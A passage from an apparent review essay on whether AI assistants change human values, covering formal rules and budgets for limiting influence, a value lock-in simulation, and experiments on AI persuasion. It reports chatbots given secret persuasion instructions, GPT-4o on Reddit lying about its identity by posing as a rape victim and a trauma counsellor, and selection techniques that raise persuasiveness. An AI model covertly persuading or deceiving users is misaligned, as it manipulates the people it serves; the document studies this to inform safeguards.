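Most of the rules seem to work. But suppose Bob is already a believer when the system arrives. A system that follows his judgement at the start will keep him a believer, and will even win him back if he loses interest, which is a small case of value lock-in. A system that looks one step ahead has a similar effect, because a believer always wants the next video.

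The same scores can also describe a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores when tired match those of ordinary Bob, and her scores after exercise match those of Bob as a conspiracy theorist. Because the scores are the same, Diana stays on the couch under the rules that protect Bob, and Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist under the rules that get her to exercise.

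Many people would want different outcomes in the two cases, though Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone. A rule that uses only these scores can't produce different outcomes, because the scores are the same in both cases. The designer has to add a judgement about which version of the person to follow, or about how the change happens, as in Ammann's test of legitimacy.

Scoring by the baseline doesn't even guarantee that a system will leave someone as they are. In another of the examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. Without the AI he would go on wanting this, so a system that follows the preferences he would have had will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, so the system has changed him by acting on the preferences he would otherwise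 have kept.

Shortening the system's planning period removes only the influence that is rewarded slowly. Clickbait is rewarded immediately, but it later makes users stop trusting the recommendations. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods.

Carroll and colleagues designed the last and most careful rule in the table to permit influence only when every version of the person would accept the result. Ordinary Bob rates each showing of conspiracy theories 110 lower than inaction, so the rule forbids it. Tired Diana also rates the nudge below inaction, so the rule forbids that too. The rule becomes more restrictive as the possible versions of a person disagree more, and in many settings it permits only inaction.

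Those versions include some that only the AI could bring about. If an assistant could talk Ines into despising home care, the Ines who despises it would have a say in whether the assistant may recommend a care service today. A less persuasive assistant couldn't produce her, so her objection wouldn't count. A limit on persuasiveness could therefore make the careful rule less paralysing, because the assistant would have fewer possible versions of Ines to satisfy. It wouldn't remove the disagreements between versions she might become without AI's influence.

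Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to either build systems that hardly act or make contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in mostly acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

### A budget for influence

If any difference at all counts as influence, a rule against influence forbids almost everything. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider zero influence an implausible goal and propose to limit its amount. Their "bounded influence" compares a person's expected preferences under the AI with their expected preferences under a reference policy, which is some other way of treating the person. The gap at time *t* is

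Δ(*t*) = distance between E[θ at *t* | AI] and E[θ at *t* | reference].

They limit both the size of the gap at any time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

Suppose Ines has three options: stay in Lisbon, do the new job remotely, or move to Toronto. Before she talks to the assistant, the chances that she would choose them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After a month they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. For preferences in this form, one measure that Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To calculate it, take the midpoint *m* between the two sets of chances *p* and *q*, here 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and average how far each set is from it:

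JS = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*).

For Ines, the two sums are 0.0305 and 0.0288, so the divergence is about 0.030 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Identical sets of chances would give 0, and sets with nothing in common would give about 0.69.

A cap of 0.01 would allow the assistant to move about 11 percentage points from staying to going, but not the 20 in this change. The divergence rises roughly with the square of the shift, so a ten-point move gives a divergence of about 0.008. Two such moves in successive months would each stay under the cap if the tester compared each month with the one before, but the second would exceed the cap if the tester compared it with the original reference.

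All this assumes that Ines would have stayed at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the assistant. Kanwal and Tran leave open which reference to compare against, but suggest minimal intervention in some settings and, in education, perhaps what a human tutor would have done. Suppose a month of talks with a good human careers adviser would have brought Ines to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35.

| Reference | Divergence if the assistant moves her to 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Divergence if the assistant leaves her at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
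|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.030 | 0 |
| Human adviser | 0.002 | 0.017 |

With a cap of 0.01, if we compare each assistant with no advice, the one that moved Ines broke the rule and the one that left her alone kept it. If we compare them with a human adviser instead, the results are reversed. The assistant that left her alone can count as influencing her too much because, if someone in her position would normally have got good advice, replacing the adviser and telling her nothing useful makes a difference to her life.

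As written, the cap on the gap limits how far Ines may be from the reference at any time, however slowly she got there, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. The budget restricts lasting changes more than brief ones. If Ines stayed ten points away from the reference, she would use 0.008 every month and exhaust a budget of 0.1 in just over a year. A shift of 20 points that faded after a month would use only 0.030. Over a long enough period, any permanent change would exceed the budget, even a small and welcome one.

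The formula can also miss large changes, because it compares averages. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of staying without the assistant, and the assistant is equally likely to raise that chance to 90% or lower it to 10%. The average is still 50%, so the measured gap is zero. The definition Carroll and colleagues use would detect this change, because it compares all the possible paths and not just their average.

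A divergence of 0.030 also doesn't show that any value has changed, since news of a good care service could shift Ines's chances in the same way. Kanwal and Tran treat beliefs separately in their model and add a rule that the AI must not make people's factual errors worse. But for cases where preferences can't be observed directly, they suggest comparing what people would choose, and choices depend on both beliefs and values.

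### The cost of holding people to their past

Old preferences are an attractive reference because developers have records of them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind tested what might happen if personal assistants pulled people towards their old preferences. They simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant, over 10,000 steps.

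In the model, a person's values are a point in a space with 60 dimensions. Another point represents the values best suited to current conditions, and it drifts as conditions change. At each step, people's values change a little at random, move towards their neighbours' values, and move towards the best-suited values as people learn from experience. The assistant also pulls people's values towards its estimate of what they value, which is always somewhat out of date because it is based on their past. People do better the closer their values are to the best-suited ones. They also let the assistant act for them when its estimate is close to their actual values, so an outdated estimate can harm them directly.

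The stronger the assistants' pull, the worse people did. Tomašev and colleagues also derived a formula for one person under steady drift. If α is the strength of the pull, λ the speed at which the assistant updates its picture, and *w* the speed at which the person learns from experience, the person's values lag behind conditions by

(1 + α/λ)/*w* steps.

With their default *w* of 0.05, the formula gives these results:

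| Strength of the pull (α) | Speed of the assistant's learning (λ) | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

Raising the pull from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the lag, and making the assistant learn five times as fast brings it back down. In simulations of sudden changes in conditions, recovery likewise took longest when the pull was strong and the assistant learned slowly, and faster learning greatly reduced the delay. In one run with an extreme change, people under a weak pull recovered quickly, while those under a strong pull remained badly adapted. They kept using their assistants heavily because they and the assistants still agreed. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, in practice, very fast updating could make the system swing back and forth.

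In an extension of the model, institutions adjust to what people value, so people who are slow to change also slow down their institutions. If institutions adjust as fast as people learn, the formula implies that, with no pull from assistants, society changes at half the pace set by outside forces. With λ at 0.1, it changes at a third of that outside pace when the pull is 0.1 and a seventh when the pull is 0.5. Value lock-in might come about this way without anyone intending it. Each assistant would only be holding its own user to familiar values, but laws and customs would change more slowly too.

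The model's main weakness is that it assumes values change for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a pull towards older values might then protect people. The model also gives everyone an assistant with the same settings and leaves out births and deaths. Because its results depend on these assumptions, they don't establish how real assistants affect people.

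The assistants in the model influence people by pulling them towards who they used to be, and people do best when this pull is close to zero. Weaker persuaders are therefore better within the model, so the result isn't evidence against limiting persuasion. The harm comes from combining influence with an outdated target, as a very persuasive assistant would if it guarded the values of the late 2020s. The model can't show what people would lose under a limit on persuasion, because its assistants can't help anyone learn.

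### Limiting the size and speed of influence

Nobody can promise that an AI will have no influence on human values, because there is no agreed way to say what those values would otherwise have been over the long run. A limit on the size of the influence doesn't need that much precision. Suppose a month with the assistant moved Ines to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, so that she was almost certain to leave. The divergence would be about 0.28 compared with no advice and 0.18 compared with the human adviser. A cap of 0.1 would forbid this shift and allow the smaller one to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, whichever reference is used. The choice of reference changes the verdict only when the cap is tight, so a limit becomes less coherent as it gets closer to forbidding all influence.

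A limit on how fast an assistant changes people's values would need even less, because evaluators could compare people with themselves a month earlier. They would still need a comparison group to separate the assistant's effect from other causes. The limit would also catch some changes that most people would welcome, such as a merchant giving up the slave trade within a week of seeing the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*. It would make more sense to treat exceeding the limit as a reason to look closely at what the assistant had said than as proof that it had done something wrong.

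Either limit could still contribute to lock-in if the reference never changed. Kanwal and Tran note that a reference of no intervention suits efforts to prevent manipulation, but not cases where a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction or discrimination. Letting the reference change as people change, for example by regularly updating the comparison group that doesn't use the assistant, would reduce the risk of lock-in. But it would also allow slow influence, because that group would gradually absorb everyone else's values.

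Per-person limits, like a ban on manipulation, also miss small influences that add up across many people. A shift of five percentage points from staying to emigrating gives a divergence of only about 0.002, well under any cap considered here, but among a million people with similar choices it would mean 50,000 more emigrants.

The budget that Kanwal and Tran propose is a rule about behaviour, and a system following it would have to estimate each user's baseline as it went along. A capability limit doesn't require these estimates. Testers could tell a system to persuade volunteers as hard as it can, and compare its results with those of skilled human advisers given the same task and time. A system would meet the limit if it couldn't move people much further than the advisers could, which would still allow some change in values.

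## Whether conversations with AI change values or only opinions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure what people believe or which policies they support. A limit meant to protect values needs evidence about values, and researchers have gathered much less of that. The most direct test so far is a small study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), in which 53 people in Hong Kong judged examples of bad behaviour before and after talking to a chatbot.

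### Five-minute talks about right and wrong

Each example was one sentence long. In one, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. In another, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved.

Participants discussed four of the eight scenarios, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that had secret instructions. If a participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot tried to lower the rating by mentioning things like the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it tried to raise it by mentioning things like lasting harm or neglected duties. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. After rating each of the other four scenarios, participants chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every scenario again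 right after the conversation, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

Only 26 of those 47 had any conversation in which the chatbot argued for a stricter view. Their average ratings were as follows:

| What they rated | What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality | Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Immorality | Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
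| Immorality | Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Punishment | Argued for a stricter view | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| Punishment | Argued for a more lenient view | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
| Punishment | Talked about something else | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

Teng and colleagues found that participants' immorality ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued, whether up or down, and that the shifts were still present two weeks later. They describe the effect as growing stronger over that time, but the further change was small enough to be due to chance.

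With both directions of persuasion combined, the chatbot had only a modest effect on punishment ratings straight after the conversation and no detectable effect two weeks later. Teng and colleagues point out that its instructions concerned immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists treat the wish to punish as a separate response that builds on moral judgement. Still, someone who had come to think an act much worse would probably want a harsher punishment for it.

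The shifts in immorality ratings are also hard to interpret, because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they would tend to drift anyway. Suppose everyone's settled view of the pilot's father is 5, but each person is equally likely to rate him 3, 5 or 7 on a given day. People who say 7 today will on average say 5 in two weeks, and so will people who say 3. A chatbot with no effect would therefore seem to have lowered the first group's ratings by two points and raised the second group's by two. The average for the comparison scenarios wouldn't reveal this effect, called regression to the mean, because it started at 5.4, close to the midpoint, and combined high ratings that would drift down with low ones that would drift up.

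Teng and colleagues checked for regression by separating the comparison scenarios that participants had first rated above 5 from those rated below 5. Straight after the conversation, ratings had changed significantly for the scenarios the chatbot had argued about, but not for either set of comparison scenarios. That counts against regression as the explanation for the immediate shifts, though not decisively. People who had spent five minutes discussing cats may have remembered the number they gave, while those who had discussed the scenario had to think about it again. A fairer comparison would have had people discuss the scenario with a chatbot that took no side.

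The check provides weaker support for lasting effects. Over the next two weeks, comparison ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly and those that had started below 5 rose somewhat, as regression to the mean predicts. The ratings the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the comparison ratings had begun to close the gap. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would need to compare the whole change, from first rating to last, between persuaded and comparison scenarios that started at similar levels. They compared only the two halves of the period separately. The problem wouldn't have arisen if the chatbot had argued in a random direction regardless of the first rating.

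Even a lasting shift might not be a change of values. How someone rates the manager depends partly on how much they value fairness at work and partly on what they assume about the case, such as whether a better candidate lost out or whether the relative had been ill. A one-sentence description doesn't include these details, and the chatbot was instructed to raise matters such as motives, missing information and whether the harm could be undone. A participant could lower their rating from 8 to 6 because they now imagined a more forgivable manager, while caring about fairness as much as before.

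If participants had come to care less about fairness itself, they should also have become more lenient about a coach who picks his nephew for the team, even though nobody had discussed that case with them. Teng and colleagues didn't test whether the shifts carried over to new cases, or ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. They infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but people can like a chatbot even when they notice it is trying to persuade them.

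### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a far larger and longer experiment, although its target was an economic policy. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, when the voters had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

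For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions to argue against whatever view they already held on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other 1,738 people used the ordinary version. At the end, 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

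The eight weeks of hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one question, about a $1,500 monthly payment, as a ballot, the hints shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that 40% of the people the chatbot was supposed to persuade never came across the subject of basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had tried to make the subject likely to come up by picking a policy that touches on jobs, money and automation. When only a third of the group had encountered it after five weeks, they added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen.

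However, lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about 0.07 SD (0.034/0.51). Exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the hints people heard were still only about a fifth as effective as the open conversation. They were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words against 212. Repetition didn't seem to make up for this, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their views shifted no further.

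Some of the effect may also have worn off before anyone measured it. The researchers surveyed people immediately after the open conversation, whereas a hint might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 SD, and among those who had done so in the last week it was 0.059. (These people weren't a random selection, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

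How long the effect of the open conversation lasted is unknown, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later when the hints had so little effect. An earlier trial on the same platform suggests it may have faded. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which was told either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD at about nine weeks, and the last figure could have been chance.

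Unlike Teng and colleagues, Velez and colleagues asked people directly whether the chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade them. Those who had received the hints were slightly more likely to say yes and slightly less willing to keep using it in future, although they had used it as much as everyone else during the experiment. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to argue harder or more often, which would make it easier to catch. The experiment doesn't show the largest effect a company could achieve, because the instructions were deliberately mild and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the same hints would probably have even less effect on views about abortion or immigration.

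Someone could turn against basic income after hearing that people would stop working, but still care about poverty as much as before. One of the three survey questions Velez and colleagues used came closer to measuring a value, since it asked whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on, whether or not they work. But they averaged it with two questions about the policy, so the score can't show whether support for that principle changed.

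### Voters in three national elections

Choosing a candidate might seem to involve people's values more deeply than forming an opinion on a policy few of them have thought about. In 2025 *Nature* published experiments in which Hause Lin and colleagues had AI talk to voters during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, explains that the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. These conversations shifted people's candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and Tadepalli puts the effects at several times those of typical political advertising.

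People seem to have been persuaded mostly by relevant facts and evidence. Simon reports a similar result from a study in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to someone's attitudes and background made little difference.

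If facts persuaded these voters, many may have kept their values and changed only their beliefs about the candidates. But facts can also affect what people consider important. A long talk about hospitals might make a voter care more about them than about taxes, even if she learns nothing new about either candidate. Asking which candidate she prefers wouldn't reveal this change.

### Getting people to listen

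For the open conversations in these studies, researchers recruited people and asked them to talk. AI persuades people very well under those conditions, and it even beat champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Outside such studies, an AI first has to get someone's attention, which Simon considers much harder than persuading them.

Tadepalli gives the example of a few campaigns that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message in the 2026 American midterm elections. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied talked for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 who replied and 170 to 340 who talked for an hour or more. Foreign propagandists have also struggled to reach people. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on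 a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker, partly because it concerns advertisements rather than conversations. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in those elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending but lost badly, and polls had underestimated their opponents by about four points in key races. But polls miss for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

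People rarely bring up politics with a chatbot on their own. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. They also cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms, when roughly 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models concerned elections or voting. Those who do raise such subjects are likely to be the people who follow politics most closely, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

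Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the experiments. Linch's best guess, with moderate uncertainty, is that today's AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and reaching a mass audience. Linch argues that experiments exaggerate AI's ability because they test narrow tasks in artificial settings. For example, an AI raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but the donations at stake were fractions of a pound.

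Linch also mentions a case where AI was more persuasive in the real world than in a test. Researchers from Zurich secretly had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to dispute. Its accounts reached the 98th percentile of users by how often they changed people's minds. In an OpenAI test based on the same forum, in which contractors rated written arguments, the model had reached only about the 78th. On the live forum, the AI also lied about who it was, posing for instance as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules normally prevent researchers from testing that sort of deception, so ordinary experiments may understate what an unscrupulous operator could do.

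The Reddit users had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, while most of the voters who got campaign texts had not asked for them. Whether a person wants to have the conversation seems to matter more than whether it takes place in a laboratory. The difficulty of getting unwilling people's attention may shrink AI's advantage without removing it. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

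### People who ask for a verdict

Indifference to politics does little to protect someone from having her values changed by a chatbot if she starts a conversation with it every evening and wants an answer. People seldom ask a chatbot about abortion law, but some ask whether their partner is treating them badly or whether they were wrong to quarrel with their mother. Those questions directly involve values, and the person asking is ready to listen.

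Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such exchanges in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and classify the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several measures.

One measure was "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that a person adopts the AI's moral judgements in place of their own. The risk is low if the AI helps a user work out what matters to them. It is moderate if the user regularly asks the AI to decide what is right, for example by asking whether they are a good person. It is severe if they hand over moral judgement altogether, for example by saying they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

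Anthropic reported that about one conversation in 2,100 was severe on this measure, one in 210 was moderate and one in 70 was mild. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe ones. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but errors of one level could still greatly change the severe count. If the model had wrongly rated one in 20 of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total.

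Around 8% of conversations with Claude about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the person's values, beliefs or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Typically, a user described a partner or relative and asked for a judgement, and Claude called the other person "toxic" or "narcissistic" or told the user to leave. Users rarely objected, and Anthropic stresses that they sought these judgements and were not passively manipulated. A ban on manipulation might therefore miss much of this influence.

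In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got higher ratings than average. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss private troubles, or different people may be leaving ratings.

None of this shows that anyone's values changed. In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the risk had been realised, such as a user coming back to say they regretted following the advice. They found signs for beliefs and actions, but none for values. They warn against taking this as evidence that no values changed, because the method could detect a change only if the person recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely would also have no reason to regret following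 the advice.

The method also treats every conversation separately. Ines might have thirty conversations in a month, each with a mild rating or none, and nobody would look at them together. The study had no information on users' values before they first used Claude, and no comparison group of similar people who didn't use it. It can show how often people invite an AI to judge for them, but not what happens to them afterwards.

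### Beliefs, policies and values

The evidence is strongest for beliefs. In experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a single conversation reduced belief in a particular conspiracy theory for at least two months. An open conversation can also shift attitudes to policies and candidates considerably, at least in the short run, but brief hints during conversations about something else hardly do. It is less clear how long the larger shifts last, and the fading in the social media trial suggests that some are temporary.

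No study has yet shown that conversations with AI lastingly change people's values, so people who favour a limit on AI persuasiveness can't cite one as evidence. Teng and colleagues probably did briefly change how people rated particular acts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* measured people's value priorities more directly, but found only a brief shift.

The results don't give opponents of a limit much support either. Velez and colleagues found a small effect from adding a sentence or two about a public policy to conversations about something else. Ines's conversations are long, personal and directly about what might change. Nobody has measured how months of such conversations affect a person's values, and there is little reason to assume that results for basic income would carry over in either direction.

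### How to test for a lasting change

A better experiment would need a question whose answer depends on values and not on beliefs about the facts. In Ines's case, researchers could ask how sure she would have to be that her father would be well looked after before she would move to Toronto. As before, she goes when *w* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, so her threshold is

*p* = 1 − *w*/*f*.

With her original weights of 4 for the work (*w*) and 10 for her father (*f*), she would need to be 60% sure. News of a good home-care service would raise her estimate of *p* but not change this threshold. If her father came to matter less to her, so that *f* fell to 7, the threshold would drop to about 43%. Real people would give much rougher answers, so researchers would need to ask about several trade-offs.

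Researchers might recruit people who are deciding whether to move away from an ageing parent and give them an assistant for three months. Each person's assistant would be randomly assigned to emphasise the reasons to stay, emphasise the reasons to go, or treat both evenly. Because the assignment wouldn't depend on anyone's first answers, regression to the mean would affect all the groups alike. The researchers would ask about the thresholds before the three months, at the end and a year later.

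The researchers would also present dilemmas the assistant had never discussed, such as whether to lend money to a brother, to see whether any change went beyond the one decision. They could count visits and phone calls to the parent, since people may say that family matters less without acting on it. Before the last survey, they would give everyone the same full account of the facts about care and careers. This should shrink any differences that came only from one-sided information and leave differences in values.

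Such a study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb is that, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations (SD). An effect of 0.1 SD would require 1,600 people per group. The 0.034 SD effect that eight weeks of hints produced would require about 14,000, although using people's earlier answers to reduce the noise would lower that number. The researchers would also have to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. Velez and colleagues paid their participants and still lost about 19% of them in eight weeks.

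The greater difficulty is ethical, because few review boards would let researchers secretly spend three months making people care less about their parents. Participants could consent if they knew that the assistant favoured one side, but they would then discount what it told them. Researchers could avoid the problem by giving some people an ordinary assistant and others none. That would measure how much assistants influence people in normal use, but a capability limit would have to be based on the most a system could change someone's values, which this experiment would not measure.

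## Whether persuasive ability can be removed from a capable system

Limiting persuasive ability would have few drawbacks if developers could remove it without affecting a system's other abilities. Ines's assistant would still explain Canadian pension rules but would be worse at changing her mind. Whether this is possible depends on what makes AI persuasive. In text conversations about politics, AI seems to persuade mainly by providing a lot of relevant information, which is also a large part of what people want from an assistant.

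### Experts against AI

Much of the evidence comes from four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy proposal for Britain from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

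To find good human opponents for the AI, the researchers ran a three-week persuasion tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The third group was professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

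| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, and the others from all three pooled.)

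For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims. Their results improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

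The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across the groups of humans and AI in the first two experiments, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since whether they thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

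The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. According to the paper, the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so its apparent effect might partly be due to something else, such as how knowledgeable a partner seems.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The first version of the paper put the ratio at nearly three, the figure Clark reported in June in the newsletter *Import AI 462*.) The AI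 was again told to supply information, this time concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. No one yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them.

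### Shorter and slower replies

The slowed AI was the same model with the same knowledge, so a developer could apparently reduce a system's persuasiveness to that of expert humans by limiting its output, without making it less intelligent. Such a limit would be simple to state and check, and nobody would need to understand how the model persuades people.

However, shortening an AI's replies sacrifices a lot of information for a fairly small loss of persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues cut the AI's words by about four-fifths and its checkable claims by about two-thirds, but its effect on opinions fell by only about 30%. It was still about twice as persuasive as a random member of the public. Shortening its replies further might not help much, given how persuasive the coached debaters were with only four or five claims.

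A milder limit may achieve nothing. In the experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, replies of half the usual length reduced belief at least as much as full-length ones. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), most of the 616 participants spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers capped its replies at 125 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 90 words. They assigned it one of the two positions in some conversations but never told it to persuade anyone. Opinions still moved towards the assigned position, and they shifted in favour of feminism when no position was assigned. A spoken assistant already talks at about human speed, so slowing its replies to the pace of human typing would do little to limit it.

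Slowing the AI would hurt Ines most when she needs detail. A 600-word comparison of Portuguese and Canadian pensions would take 11 messages and about 17 minutes. A student would wait just as long for a worked solution to a problem. Short replies could also make advice more one-sided. Fifty-five words is enough to tell Ines that her father has friends in his building, but probably not to add how quickly an 81-year-old's health can fail.

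A developer could apply the limit only to contested questions and exempt tax and prescriptions. But pensions are part of Ines's decision, and the facts about them may persuade her more than any speech about ambition. The limit would also have to cover more than one conversation, because at 12 claims an evening the slowed assistant would still give her 360 in a month.

### Size, training and instructions

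An earlier study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined several possible causes of persuasiveness. It had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. The study compared models of different sizes, varied their instructions, and tested the effect of post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial training on text.

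| Change | Effect on persuasiveness, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | +3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

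The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in OpenAI's post-training. For the third row, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This method increased the persuasiveness of openly available models most, and added only about 0.6 points for commercial ones.

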